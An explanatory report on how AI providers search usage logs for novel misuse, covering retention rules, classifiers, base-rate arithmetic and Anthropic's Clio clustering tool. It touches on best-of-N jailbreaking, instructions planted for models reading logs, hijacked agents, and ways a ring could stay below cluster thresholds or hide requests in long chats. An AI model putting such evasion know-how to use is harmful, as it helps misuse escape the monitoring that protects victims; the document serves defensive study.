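# Detecting New Kinds of AI Misuse in Usage Logs Before They Cause Harm

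## What usage logs contain and why new misuse is hard to find in them

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to large language models, AI systems that read and write text and can also operate software. Most customers use the models for ordinary work. A few use them to run scams, break into computers or fill social media with propaganda. Because these models run on the provider's machines or on those of a cloud partner, every request, honest or not, can leave a trace there. The records that a provider keeps of prompts, responses, tool calls, accounts, payments and connections are its usage logs. (Models that people download and run on their own hardware leave no such record with the developer.)

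Much of the search for misuse in these logs is routine, with software comparing each conversation to kinds of abuse the provider already knows. It is harder to find a novel misuse pattern, one that the provider's rules and software do not yet describe, before anyone gets hurt. A new fraud scheme may well leave traces in the logs from its first day, but they are unmarked among a very large number of innocent conversations. Part of the difficulty is statistical, and network security teams encountered it decades ago.

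### What a provider records, and for how long

Usage logs contain the prompts that users send and the responses that the model returns. When the model works as an agent, carrying out a task by running software, the logs also contain its tool calls, which are the searches, commands and file edits it requested, along with the results. OpenAI's "abuse monitoring logs" for its API, the interface through which other companies' programs call its models, can hold prompts, responses and the outputs of classifiers. A classifier is a model trained to label a conversation or account as showing a known kind of misuse.

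Metadata is everything in the logs except the conversation text, including times, volumes, network addresses and payment details. OpenAI's documentation puts account information, usage statistics, billing information and support requests in a separate category called "system data". Metadata is harder for a suspect to disguise than the text. Someone who runs forty accounts can easily have each one chat about a different topic, but it takes money and effort to pay with forty unrelated cards, use forty unrelated connections, and keep the accounts' active hours from lining up.

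Providers often keep the text of prompts and responses for only a short time. OpenAI keeps its abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. The retention period for the Gemini API is 55 days, according to Google's *Abuse monitoring* page. Google Cloud, which sells models to businesses, may log a customer's prompts for most models after a classifier detects possible misuse, and it stores those prompts for up to 90 days. For models it designates "Advanced AI", including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, it logs every prompt and response and keeps them for up to 30 days. Some business customers also have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider does not keep their prompts and responses.

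Consumer products follow different retention rules. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company removes a chat from its storage within 30 days after a user deletes it. If automated systems have flagged the chat as a violation, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. It applies the same limits to flagged chats in its commercial products.

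These rules keep text longest when existing classifiers flag it, so evidence of a new misuse pattern, which by definition those classifiers do not recognise, is deleted sooner. An investigator who learns in June that an API customer has been preparing something since March may find only the last month of prompts. Account and billing records may go back further, which is one reason investigators rely on them.

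Storing logs for longer would help, but it would reduce the privacy of everyone else whose conversations are in them. Providers try to limit this harm by restricting who can read the logs. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can by default read the conversations it retains from its Mythos-class models, which are its most capable. A small set of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled path, for example after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

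### Classifiers, anomaly detection and the choice of what to judge

A provider can collect examples of misuse it has already seen, such as phishing emails or requests for malware, train a classifier on them and run it over new conversations. It can also use anomaly detection, which means modeling normal use and investigating whatever departs from it, with no prior description of the misuse. Network security has had the same division since the 1980s, with "signatures" of known attacks in place of classifiers. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Stefan Axelsson, 2000) describes the tradeoffs. Signature systems find known attacks quickly and efficiently but have difficulty with unknown ones. In one large evaluation that Axelsson reviewed, run for the US military research agency DARPA, their detection rates fell sharply on attacks they had not encountered before.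 Anomaly detection may find novel attacks, as well as abuses of legitimate access that nobody could write a rule for. But it needs more computing power, and a patient attacker can train the system to treat the attack as normal.

A language classifier handles new variations better than a network signature does. One trained on phishing emails will probably catch an email that imitates a bank that wasn't in its training data, so novelty is a matter of degree. The classifier tends to miss misuse in which each message looks like a legitimate request. A request to tidy up a spreadsheet of names and home addresses might come from a wedding planner or an extortionist, and nothing in the request shows which. Clustering, a technique related to anomaly detection, is meant to address this problem by using software to group conversations by meaning so that analysts can review the groups.

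Whatever its detection method, a provider has to decide whether to judge one conversation, one account, or a group of accounts. Anthropic argues for looking beyond the single request. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through, and each variation alone looks like a failed attempt. The company also says its classifiers can detect state espionage and data-extortion campaigns only when they can analyze many requests together. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service makes a similar distinction, with one component that rates the severity of each prompt and response and another that examines a customer's usage over time, including how often harmful content appears and how severe it is.

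The next level up is groups of accounts. Metadata is especially useful here because a shared card or network address can link accounts whose conversations have nothing in common. But these links can also mislead, since students at one university share network addresses, and employees of one company may share a payment card and spend all day on nearly identical tasks. An investigator who follows a shared card will have looked at many people's data before knowing whether it leads to a fraud ring or a legitimate business.

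### From signal to action

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how the company handles a case. Anthropic detects concerning activity through its own tools and enforcement staff, and also through intelligence partners and public sources, so a case can begin outside the logs, for example with a tip from a security firm. Investigators then review the activity to understand what the person was doing and how. They try to identify who is behind it only where the evidence allows. Anthropic disrupts the operation by banning the accounts, then uses what it has learned to strengthen its classifiers, policies and product safeguards. When relevant, it shares its findings with governments, other investigators and the public.

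For novel misuse, the strengthening stage matters most in the long run because that is when the pattern stops being novel. The first case may take weeks of human work, but a good classifier built from that work can detect the next one in seconds.

The stages need not happen in order. A provider can ban an account without knowing whose it is, and attribution may take months longer or never succeed. Investigation and disruption can also conflict, because a ban alerts the operator that the provider has noticed, but watching for longer lets the misuse continue. A provider can also take milder steps than a ban. On Google Cloud, authorised employees may assess flagged prompts and ask the customer for an explanation. Suspension or termination can follow if the customer does not address the behaviour, or if the abuse is severe or keeps happening.

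Whether the provider acts in time depends on four dates: the first misuse, its detection, the cut-off of access and the first harm. Lead time is the time from the provider's first effective action, usually the cut-off, to the first harm. Suppose a scammer opens an account on March 1 and starts preparing a scheme. Software flags the account on March 10, and staff ban it on March 14. If the first victim would have lost money on March 20, the lead time is six days. If the first victim lost money on March 5, the lead time is minus nine days, though the ban may still have protected later victims.

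Several things push lead time below zero. Sometimes the misuse is itself the attack, as when a model helps break into a computer, and damage can follow within minutes. In other cases, a pattern becomes visible only after many requests, and the early ones have already done harm. Flagged cases also wait in a queue for a human reviewer. When a victim's complaint starts the case, lead time is negative from the outset. Because the definition includes the word "effective", a flag that nobody acts on provides no lead time, and neither does a ban that the operator evades by switching accounts.

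Lead time is hard to measure when a provider cuts off misuse before it causes harm, because the harm never happens and so has no date. Negative lead times, where the harm came first, can be recorded to the hour, but positive ones are mostly estimates of what would have happened. Outsiders therefore have little to check against when a provider announces that it stopped an operation early.

### The arithmetic of rare misuse

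A provider could act earlier by acting on weaker signals, but then it would suspect more innocent people. How many more depends on the base rate, the share of all accounts or conversations that are in fact malicious. Two further numbers describe the detector. Its detection rate is the share of malicious accounts that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of innocent accounts that it flags. What an investigator cares about is precision, the share of flagged accounts that are in fact malicious. Bayes' theorem connects them:

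precision = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. The numerator is the share of all accounts that trigger true alarms, and the denominator is the share that trigger any alarm.

Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 are malicious, so b is 0.0001. Its detector flags 90% of the malicious accounts and 1% of the innocent ones. That produces 90 true alarms and 9,999 false alarms (1% of 999,900 innocent accounts). Precision is 90 ÷ 10,089, or about 0.9%, so investigators will look into about 111 innocent accounts for every malicious one they find.

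Catching more of the malicious accounts would barely improve precision. Even if the detector caught all 100, precision would rise only to about 1%. Precision depends mainly on the false-positive rate. For half the flags to be right, false alarms must fall to 90, the number of true ones, among 999,900 innocent accounts. That is a rate of 0.009%, or about one innocent account in 11,000, which is about 111 times lower than the rate of the detector above. For nine flags in ten to be right, the rate has to be about one in 100,000.

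The number of false flags depends heavily on whether the provider judges accounts or conversations. Suppose the 1% false-flag rate applies to each conversation instead of each account, and a typical innocent user has 20 conversations. If the errors are independent, that user has an 18% chance of at least one false flag, and the provider would flag about 182,000 innocent people.

Published tests often obscure this problem because they contain far too many attacks. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors for a related problem, agents that an attacker has redirected by planting instructions in something the agent reads. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples in the test sets, and no evaluation varied that share. They then ran their own detectors at lower attack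 rates. One detector ranked a random attacked session above a random clean one 88% of the time, which would look fine in most papers. With attacks at 2% of sessions, its precision was 7.6%, or 12.2 false alerts for each true one. That 2% is still two hundred times the base rate in the worked example.

Abbasi and colleagues also varied the share of clean sessions that resemble attacks. That alone moved precision between 3.9% and 11.7%. Precision measured on one population of users is therefore a poor guide to precision on another, and a provider with many customers who are security researchers or chemists should expect lower precision than a provider with few.

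### Two arguments from network security

Axelsson made the base-rate argument for computer networks when many researchers were mainly trying to raise detection rates. He imagined a small installation with a few dozen users and machines that produces 1,000,000 audit records a day. Two intrusions happen each day, and each touches about ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events, two of which are intrusions. With a perfect detection rate and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about two thirds of the alarms would be real. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, 58% would be real. If the false-alarm rate were 1 in 1,000, only around 2% would be real, even with perfect detection.

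Axelsson also considered the person who answers the alarms. He found no experiments on computer security staff, so he turned to studies of operators in power stations, mills and ships. They suggested that most people lose faith in an alarm that is wrong half the time. If so, a false alarm wastes time and also makes the next true alarm easier to dismiss. Axelsson then compared published detectors with his requirement. Anomaly detection, the method that promises to find new attacks, raised the most false alarms. Every result he had for it showed a false-alarm rate at least ten times too high, though the results covered only two systems, both from one study. The best of the other detectors came close to meeting the requirement. He left open whether anyone could detect novel intrusions without anomaly detection.

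Ten years later Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson, in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), asked why so much academic work on anomaly detection had produced so few systems that network operators ran. They answered that machine learning is good at recognising more of what it has already seen. Spam filters work because engineers can train them on plenty of both spam and ordinary mail. A detector of novel attacks has only ordinary traffic to learn from, so it must treat everything else as suspect. That works in a closed world, where the examples of normal behaviour are complete, but network traffic varies so much from hour to hour and site to site that harmless oddities turn up all the time. Unusual activity is therefore seldom malicious.

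Sommer and Paxson also described a "semantic gap" between detecting unusual activity and knowing what it means. An anomaly detector can flag that a machine's traffic deviates from its usual profile, but an expert must then investigate each alarm to determine whether someone is breaking in. A false alarm therefore takes far more work to handle than a bad suggestion from a shop's recommendation engine, which a customer can dismiss in a moment.

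Conversations with a language model seem, if anything, more varied than network traffic. Someone who asks about poisons at four in the morning may be a novelist or a nurse on the night shift. People use each new model in ways the provider has never logged before, and nearly all of these uses are innocent. Misuse can also look ordinary, because a competent swindler asks for polite, well-spelled messages, which is a very ordinary request.

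### What changes when the detector can read

Language models help most with the semantic gap. Older detectors returned a score, but a language model can read a suspicious conversation and write down what the user seems to be doing and which passages support that reading, which gives the investigator a claim to check. Chat logs make this easier because they are in human language and users often state their purpose in them. Ma, Yang and Chen (2026), in *LLM4Log*, reviewed 145 papers on language models applied to software logs and found the main gains in the same area, where the models can recognise one kind of event under different wordings and combine logs with other evidence. They also list risks, including cost, privacy and invented details that mislead the people responding to an incident. Usage logs add another risk because the suspect wrote much of the text, and may have lied about their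 purpose or planted instructions for the model that reads it.

False alarms have been harder to reduce. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from 2025 on system logs from computers, some under attack and some in ordinary use. The models had to decide whether each chunk of log showed an attack. On the portion drawn from a large public DARPA dataset, all five models caught all five attacks, but they also flagged a lot of harmless activity. GPT-5 and its smaller version each flagged 12 of 145 benign chunks, about 8%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 116, or 80%. The models' explanations were mostly accurate when their verdicts were right. Their mistakes often came from oddly named files or programs, or from a lot of activity at once. Here again, as Sommer and Paxson complained, the unusual was mistaken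 for the malicious. Newer models may well do better, and system logs differ from chats, but GPT-5's false alarm rate, applied to the million accounts above, would put about 83,000 innocent ones under suspicion.

The most encouraging result for detecting novel misuse comes from Abbasi and colleagues, who found that checking the purpose of an agent's actions worked better on unfamiliar attacks than matching learned patterns. Detectors trained on one collection of hijacked agents did no better than chance on another. AlignmentCheck, which was trained on neither collection, ranked attacked sessions above clean ones 93% of the time. It uses a language model to check whether the agent's latest action serves a goal the user never set. But when the tool used an open-weight Llama model and 2% of sessions were attacked, its own decision rule had a precision of 9.6%, or about nine false alerts for each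 true one.

A model that reads conversations is probably more useful as a second stage than as a first. In the worked example, if it reads the 10,089 flagged accounts, keeps 90% of the malicious ones and wrongly keeps 1% of the innocent ones, 81 malicious and about 100 innocent accounts remain. That is a precision of 45%, and a small team can investigate 181 accounts properly. However, the two stages together miss 19 malicious accounts, and the model has read the conversations of 9,999 innocent people. The calculation also assumes that the two stages make mistakes independently, which is optimistic. The first stage flagged those 9,999 accounts because something about them resembles misuse, and the same resemblance may well mislead the model.

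## Clio: grouping conversations to find misuse nobody was looking for

A model that reads only flagged accounts cannot find misuse that the first detector missed. Clio, a tool Anthropic described in December 2024, starts from ordinary traffic instead. It can sort hundreds of thousands of chats into groups by meaning and give each group a short title, so that an analyst can read titles instead of chats (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). The paper compares the tool to Google Trends, which shows what people search for but not who searched. Anthropic has since renamed Clio to Anthropic Insights, though most of what the company has published about finding misuse this way dates from 2024 and uses the old name.

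Clio was built partly to find "unknown unknowns", risks that nobody at the company had thought to test for. Unlike a classifier, it needs no examples of misuse to learn from. But it only groups conversations, and a person still has to notice that something in the groups looks wrong.

### From conversations to a map

A run begins with a sample of conversations. Analysts can draw the sample at random or first filter the conversations with a screener, a small model that classifies each one by a single yes-or-no question, such as whether it relates to an election.

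Clio then answers a fixed set of questions about each conversation. Tamkin and colleagues call these answers facets. A simple program can compute some of them, such as the number of turns. A language model (Claude 3 Haiku in the 2024 version) supplies the rest, including the language, the task and a score from 1 to 5 for how concerning the conversation is. The most important facet for grouping is a summary of what the user wanted, in at most two sentences. The model is prompted to leave out names and to assume neither good nor bad faith. In one example from a public collection of chats, a user wants a caption for a video about why small businesses should use video marketing. The summary keeps only the request for a caption and the general subject.

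Next, an embedding model turns each summary into 768 numbers, which serve as coordinates for a point representing the conversation. Summaries with similar meanings get nearby points even if they share few words.

An algorithm known as k-means then divides the points into clusters. The analyst picks the number of clusters, k, and the algorithm looks for k centres that make this sum as small as possible:

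sum over all conversations i of ‖xᵢ − cᵢ‖²

Here xᵢ is the point for conversation i and cᵢ is the centre nearest to it. The algorithm starts with rough guesses for the centres. It then assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats these two steps until little changes. Every conversation ends up in exactly one cluster, even if it fits badly. k can be many thousands. Anthropic keeps the exact values of k secret because someone running many accounts could use them to estimate how much traffic they could send without forming a distinct cluster.

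A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then reads 50 summaries drawn at random from each cluster and the 50 nearest summaries from outside it. It writes a two-sentence description and a title of up to ten words, both meant to distinguish the cluster from its neighbours. The prompt calls for blunt, specific titles and gives "Generate blog spam for gambling websites" as a good example. The request for a video caption ended up in the cluster titled "Create engaging social media captions for diverse topics".

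Reading thousands of titles would be tedious, so Clio also arranges the clusters in a hierarchy. It embeds the titles and descriptions, splits them into neighbourhoods of about 40 clusters, and has Claude propose broader categories for each neighbourhood. Claude then merges duplicate categories, assigns each cluster to the best one, and renames each category to fit its clusters. The process repeats until the top level has at most a few dozen categories. The caption cluster went into a category about social media content, which in turn went into one about digital marketing.

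Finally, analysts explore the resulting clusters as a tree or a two-dimensional map. They can colour the map by another facet, by how fast each cluster is growing, or by how often safety classifiers flagged its conversations. They can also cluster the conversations again by a different facet. For example, clustering by prompting style is probably better than clustering by topic for finding a ring of accounts that share a template but vary the subject.

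### The research version and the safety version

The paper's claims about privacy apply to only one of Clio's two modes, research mode. In this mode, the models that summarise conversations and describe clusters are told to omit private details. The software also discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and a final model removes any descriptions that could identify someone. Tamkin and colleagues tested these layers on 5,000 conversations. An automated auditor judged that private information appeared in about 10% of the raw conversations, about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. Outsiders have since tested these protections in an attack published as *CLIOPATRA* (2026) and in an audit that Anthropic arranged the same year.

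In safety mode, Anthropic drops the minimum cluster sizes and the privacy audit, and authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Anthropic's customer help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* calls this "a different version of Clio". When a cluster looks suspicious, a small number of designated staff on the Trust and Safety team may read the conversations in it.

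Safety mode needs to work roughly this way because a search for abusive accounts is of little use if it can't name them, and a minimum of, say, 100 accounts per cluster would hide every smaller ring. But a customer who knows only that Clio is "privacy-preserving" would misunderstand the safety version, where users are protected mostly by Anthropic's control over who has access.

The two modes also draw on different traffic. The research results in the 2024 paper come only from free and Pro users of Claude.ai, while safety runs also cover part of the traffic from Anthropic's own API. Both leave out certain accounts, such as trusted organisations with zero data retention agreements, so misuse inside those organisations would not appear in either set of results. When a research run reveals violations of Anthropic's rules, the company gives the aggregated results to its Safeguards team, which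 handles misuse.

### Accuracy and cost

To test whether the clusters reflect what is in the conversations, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 synthetic chats in 15 languages, covering 20 known categories such as financial planning and theological questions. Clio summarised and clustered the chats without access to the categories, then assigned each cluster to the best-fitting category. It put 94% of the chats in the right category, compared with the 5% expected from random guessing. Accuracy was lowest in Georgian, at just under 93%.

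A second test, more relevant to misuse, used 19,488 synthetic chats on 18 "concerning" subjects, such as making illegal drugs. Accuracy fell to 84%. The authors suspect that Claude was evasive about such material, both when it wrote the chats and when it processed them. Some categories also overlapped, such as fringe conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice.

Anthropic's staff also checked the individual steps by hand. They reviewed summaries of 200 real conversations, half of which safety tools had flagged, and found that 96% were accurate. Most errors came from long conversations where the summary left out some of the user's requests. In a separate check of 5,904 cluster assignments, about 3% of the conversations in an average cluster did not clearly belong there.

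These results are good evidence that Clio can map ordinary use, but weaker evidence that it can find misuse. The categories in the first synthetic test had nearly a thousand chats each on average, and the test measured whether Clio could recover them. The researchers did not test whether an analyst would spot a small ring of accounts, say forty, hidden among the 19,476 chats. That test would give a detection rate and a false-positive rate for misuse, and the paper reports neither.

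Clio was cheap to run even in 2024. The paper estimates a cost of $48.81 for 100,000 conversations, or about a twentieth of a cent each. Reading and summarising the conversations accounts for $45.00 of that, describing the clusters for $3.75 and building the hierarchy for six cents. The estimate assumes that conversations average 1,000 tokens, the word fragments used to price model use. Agents produce much longer records, and at 100,000 tokens per conversation the same calculation gives about $2,500, which a large company can still easily afford. The attention of the people who read the cluster titles therefore probably limits this kind of search more than computing costs do.

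### Sixty spammers and one poisoner

A hypothetical example shows what clustering can and cannot reveal. Suppose a provider handles 100,000 conversations in a week, and an analyst runs Clio on all of them with k set to 1,000, so the average cluster holds 100 conversations. One spammer controls 60 accounts and uses each for three conversations that week. In every conversation, the spammer asks for search keywords to promote websites that sell the same diet pill.

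An investigator who opened one of these accounts would see three polite marketing requests, like those of any small business. A classifier trained on harmful text would be unlikely to flag them, and a model scoring them for concern would probably give each a 1. But the 180 summaries are nearly identical, so their points lie very close together, and k-means will probably give them a cluster of their own. The analyst sees a cluster that wasn't there the week before, with a title like "Generate search keywords for diet pill websites" and 180 conversations from 60 accounts. The cluster might have an innocent explanation, such as homework for a marketing class, which an investigator can check by looking at whether the accounts share payment cards, connections or active hours.

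Suppose that in the same week, one person asks how a heart drug interacts with other medicines and mentions wanting to poison a relative. Clio groups the summary of that conversation with 399 others about drug interactions, from patients, nurses and pharmacy students. The model that writes the cluster's title reads 50 of the 400 summaries, so it has a one-in-eight chance of reading this one. Even if it does, the title has to fit the other 399. If that conversation scores 5 for concern and the rest score 1, the cluster's average is (399 × 1 + 5) ÷ 400, or 1.01, so it looks like a harmless medical topic on the map.

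Lowering the minimum cluster size does not help, because the conversation was never in a separate cluster. A classifier that judges one conversation at a time has a decent chance of catching the poisoner but almost no chance of catching the spammer.

Sampling can hide the spam ring too. Suppose the provider handles 10 million conversations a week, and the 100,000 are a random 1% of them. Only about two of the ring's 180 conversations would be in the sample, so the ring would be as invisible as the poisoner. It would need about 18,000 conversations to show up as before.

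Running Clio on all 10 million conversations would cost only about $4,900 at the 2024 estimate. But if k stays at 1,000, the average cluster holds 10,000 conversations and will probably absorb the ring. If k rises to 100,000, the ring may get its own cluster again, but somebody has to find its title among 100,000 others. The hierarchy makes that search easier, but the titles near the top are vaguer, so "keywords for diet pill websites" might become "marketing assistance". The screener often works better because it limits the sample to one subject, so small groups within it stand out.

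Volume also affects lead time, because a ring has to grow before Clio can detect it and may be doing damage the whole time. If the spammer publishes a page after every conversation, 180 spam pages are online by the time the cluster appears in the full data, and 18,000 by the time it appears in the sample. Clustering can give a positive lead time when an operator needs to prepare at scale before doing harm, for example by building hundreds of fake profiles before contacting the first victim. A positive lead time is much less likely when each conversation leads directly to harm.

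### What Anthropic's staff found

The 2024 paper reports three cases of misuse that Clio helped to uncover. In the first, many automated accounts on the free version of Claude.ai were asking for search-engine keywords about the same topic, to produce spam that would rank highly in search results. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but running the coordinated accounts did. Staff identified the network in late September 2024 and removed it, according to Anthropic's announcement, *Clio* (2024).

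Another large cluster came from accounts that used an identical, complex prompt structure to get Claude to engage in sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic's rules prohibit such content, but the company generally does not ban an account for a single violation. It removed these accounts because they were acting together.

The third case involved resale. A large amount of traffic from several accounts looked suspicious, and investigators concluded that the accounts were selling access to Claude without permission. (A business like this is a relay, and some relays have since grown to thousands of accounts.)

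The authors argue that simpler tools would have missed some of this misuse. Several of the operations used formats that a search for matching text would not have caught, but Clio grouped them because it compares meanings. Their argument seems plausible for the spam, where software can reword the same request endlessly. It is less convincing for the resellers, because counting requests per account might have revealed the high volume.

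All three cases involved kinds of abuse that Anthropic had already prohibited: spam, explicit content and resale. Staff discovered particular operations that existing checks had missed. This is useful, but it is weaker evidence that clustering can reveal a kind of harm nobody has thought of. Tamkin and colleagues also do not report how many accounts were in each network, when the misuse began, or how many suspicious clusters turned out to be innocent. Without those figures, outsiders cannot calculate the lead time or the precision.

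Anthropic also used Clio to look for unforeseen problems with a new feature. In October 2024 it released an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer by clicking and typing as a person would. Staff had tested the feature for dangers beforehand but did not believe they could anticipate everything, so after the launch they ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude was using a computer. The paper says the results helped them refine their safety measures and act against accounts that broke the rules, but it gives no examples.

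Before the US elections of November 2024, Anthropic staff used the screener to select conversations that related even loosely to US politics or voting, then clustered them. Many clusters were benign, such as questions about how the political system works or requests for help with academic research. Staff looked more closely at others, often by running Clio again on a narrower sample, and removed some accounts. Most of the activity they removed was general campaign work that Anthropic's rules prohibited, such as producing campaign material, rather than a new form of election interference. This is only somewhat reassuring about what was happening on Claude.ai, because Clio cannot prove that something is absent, as the paper acknowledges.

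### Checking the classifiers

Clio can also find mistakes in a provider's existing classifiers, a use that may matter more day to day. Tamkin and colleagues took 500,000 Claude.ai conversations from two weeks in late October and November 2024. For each cluster, they calculated the average concern score that Claude gave the conversations and the share that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged.

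Across clusters, the concern score and how often the classifiers flagged a cluster had a correlation of r = 0.71, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together and 0 that they were unrelated. The concern score therefore accounts for about half of the variation in how often clusters were flagged (0.71² ≈ 0.5). The two methods broadly agreed, but there is still plenty of disagreement to investigate.

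A cluster with many flags and a low concern score probably contains false positives. The authors found several. The classifiers flagged job seekers who asked for help with their own résumés, perhaps because résumés are full of personal details and Anthropic prohibits using Claude to track people. They also flagged programming questions that touched on security or networking, which looked like hacking, and players of the fantasy game Dungeons & Dragons who discussed how much damage a character's flaming sword would do.

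Clusters with few flags and a high concern score suggest that the classifiers missed conversations they should have flagged. The classifiers often missed sexually explicit material when the user asked for a translation of it. They flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a cluster about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

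A reviewer who reads flagged conversations one by one might dismiss each résumé as an isolated mistake. A cluster shows that the mistake is systematic, so engineers can correct it for everyone. The detector in the earlier example flags 9,999 innocent accounts for every 90 malicious ones. Suppose 2,000 of those innocent accounts belong to job seekers. Fixing that one error raises precision only from 0.9% to 1.1%, but it stops the detector from flagging 2,000 innocent people.

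The comparison uses the concern score as the correct answer, so it is only as reliable as that score. Human ratings give the score some support. On 200 conversations, they had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the model's scores, meaning the two ranked the conversations similarly by seriousness. But the score and the classifiers can miss the same misuse. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company's classifiers were themselves versions of Claude by August 2025. If one Claude model fails to recognise a new scam as harmful, another may well fail too, and the cluster will then score low on both measures. This method is therefore better at repairing classifiers for known kinds of misuse than at discovering new kinds.

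### Why a cluster is only a lead

Anthropic does not automatically ban accounts for appearing in a suspicious cluster. The reason Tamkin and colleagues give is that some of the people in the cluster may have done nothing wrong. In the spam example, if 3% of conversations were in the wrong cluster, a ban on everyone in it would also affect the people behind about five unrelated conversations. That estimate assumes the cluster's title is accurate. If the 60 accounts belonged to a marketing class, every ban would be a mistake.

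Cluster titles can make conversations sound more harmful than they are. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic let three outside research groups design studies, which it ran with the tool on about 250,000 conversations each. The guide it wrote to help them interpret the results, included in Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), warns that cluster descriptions sometimes "assume the worst", for example by calling ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". One cause is the prompt, which states a slight preference for clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour. Another is that Claude tends to find a problem when asked to look for one. The guide describes this as favouring recall over precision, which means catching more of the real problems but also raising more false alarms. That is sensible when the tool is used to find leads,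 but the false alarms are a good reason not to use it to decide bans.

The same guide notes that two runs on the same data will produce different clusters. This makes it harder to follow an operation over time, because when a cluster seems to shrink from one week to the next, Clio may only have grouped the conversations differently. Clio also puts each conversation in a single cluster, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. This could help someone hide a harmful request in a long chat about something else. Clio's summaries offer some protection. In the 2024 checks, when the summary of a long conversation left something out, it tended to keep the more harmful requests.

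Clio would have other limits even if every step worked perfectly. It sees only conversations, so it cannot establish what a user did afterwards or whether their stated purpose was true. It can miss an operator who divides a task among several companies' models. Its authors also say it is unsuitable for detecting "a single example of extreme misuse", because it looks for patterns across many conversations. This is a severe limitation for some of the worst possible outcomes, such as one person planning a killing.

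Anthropic's partial answer is a second system that examines one account at a time. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues described it in February 2025 in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*. A model condenses each interaction, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a few hundred. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and reports on the overall pattern, citing particular interactions so that a human reviewer can check them. The paper's example is a click farm, which defrauds advertisers by generating fake clicks. A single request to click a button could just as well come from someone testing a website, but hundreds of them together may suggest a click farm.

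The model works from a list of possible harms and has instructions to flag anything else that is plainly harmful. It once flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the list did not cover. That is a better example of finding unanticipated misuse than any of the three Clio cases, and it involved the sort of rare behaviour that a large cluster would hide. Staff judged 96% of the summaries of individual interactions accurate enough to decide whether harm was involved. Apart from the work of known testers, the most harmful behaviour they had found by then was a small amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

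The two systems catch different kinds of misuse. A per-account summary would have a fair chance of catching the poisoner, but it would probably pass all 60 of the spammer's accounts because each made only three polite requests. Neither system would do well against someone who spreads a serious plan thinly over many accounts and changes the subject each time. To catch that person, investigators need metadata or an outside tip.

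### Similar systems at other companies

Other providers have published much less about searching their logs for unknown misuse. Google's closest counterpart is Calliope, a research method that Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues presented in *CALLIOPE* (October 2026). They object to the middle of Clio's pipeline, which converts a detailed written summary into coordinates, clusters the coordinates and then has a model work out what the clusters mean. Calliope works with text throughout. A model writes a summary and a few keywords for each conversation, the software counts the keywords, and a model proposes topics from the most common ones. Calliope then sorts the summaries into those topics and repeats the process within each topic.

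Cohen and colleagues evaluate Calliope for topic discovery. It relies on common keywords, so it would be poor at detecting rare misuse, but its leftover group might interest an investigator. K-means forces every conversation into a cluster, while Calliope can set aside a conversation that fits none of its topics. A new kind of misuse might well end up there, along with many harmless oddities.

OpenAI has said that it looks for patterns as well, without explaining much about how. In a 2025 report on threats, which Gizmodo covered, it wrote that it concentrates on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions". It gave more detail in August 2026, when it previewed a system for business customers with zero data retention agreements. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that its existing checks for these customers judge each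 interaction separately, and that some serious risks become visible only across several. The new system, Private Safety Processing, is meant to examine related interactions automatically, while the content stays on the customer's own machines or in storage that only the customer can decrypt. OpenAI's staff receive the category and severity of an alert and never the conversation, unless the customer chooses to share it. (Images that may show child sexual abuse are an exception, because the law requires OpenAI to report them.)

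Anthropic, by contrast, requires business customers who want its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to accept 30 days of data retention, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported. When Anthropic's investigators learn of a new pattern, they can go back through the past month of data. But the requirement conflicts with promises some customers had made to their own clients that nobody would keep the data.

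OpenAI's design protects those customers better, but it may be weaker against novel misuse. Clio depends on a person who notices an unfamiliar cluster and is allowed to read what is inside. With Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's investigators see only an alert's category and severity, and it isn't clear what category the system would give to misuse nobody had defined. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that, at the time of the preview, outsiders could not check whether the system could trace patterns across interactions that no employee reads. OpenAI planned to begin the rollout and publish a technical paper in September 2026.

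## Urania and Cliopatra: studying usage without exposing users

Restricting which employees can open conversations does not protect users once a company publishes what it learned from those conversations. Anthropic has released cluster descriptions from Clio's research mode, and anyone can search them for traces of a particular person. A provider can guard against this with filters like Clio's, which remove private details and discard small clusters. Alternatively, it can use differential privacy, which adds a measured amount of randomness to the results so that no single conversation could have changed them much.

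Tamkin and colleagues chose layers of filtering because they thought formal privacy guarantees would be hard to apply to a tool that produces rich text. They expected each layer to catch some of what the others missed, but they tested the layers only on ordinary conversations and did not try to make them fail.

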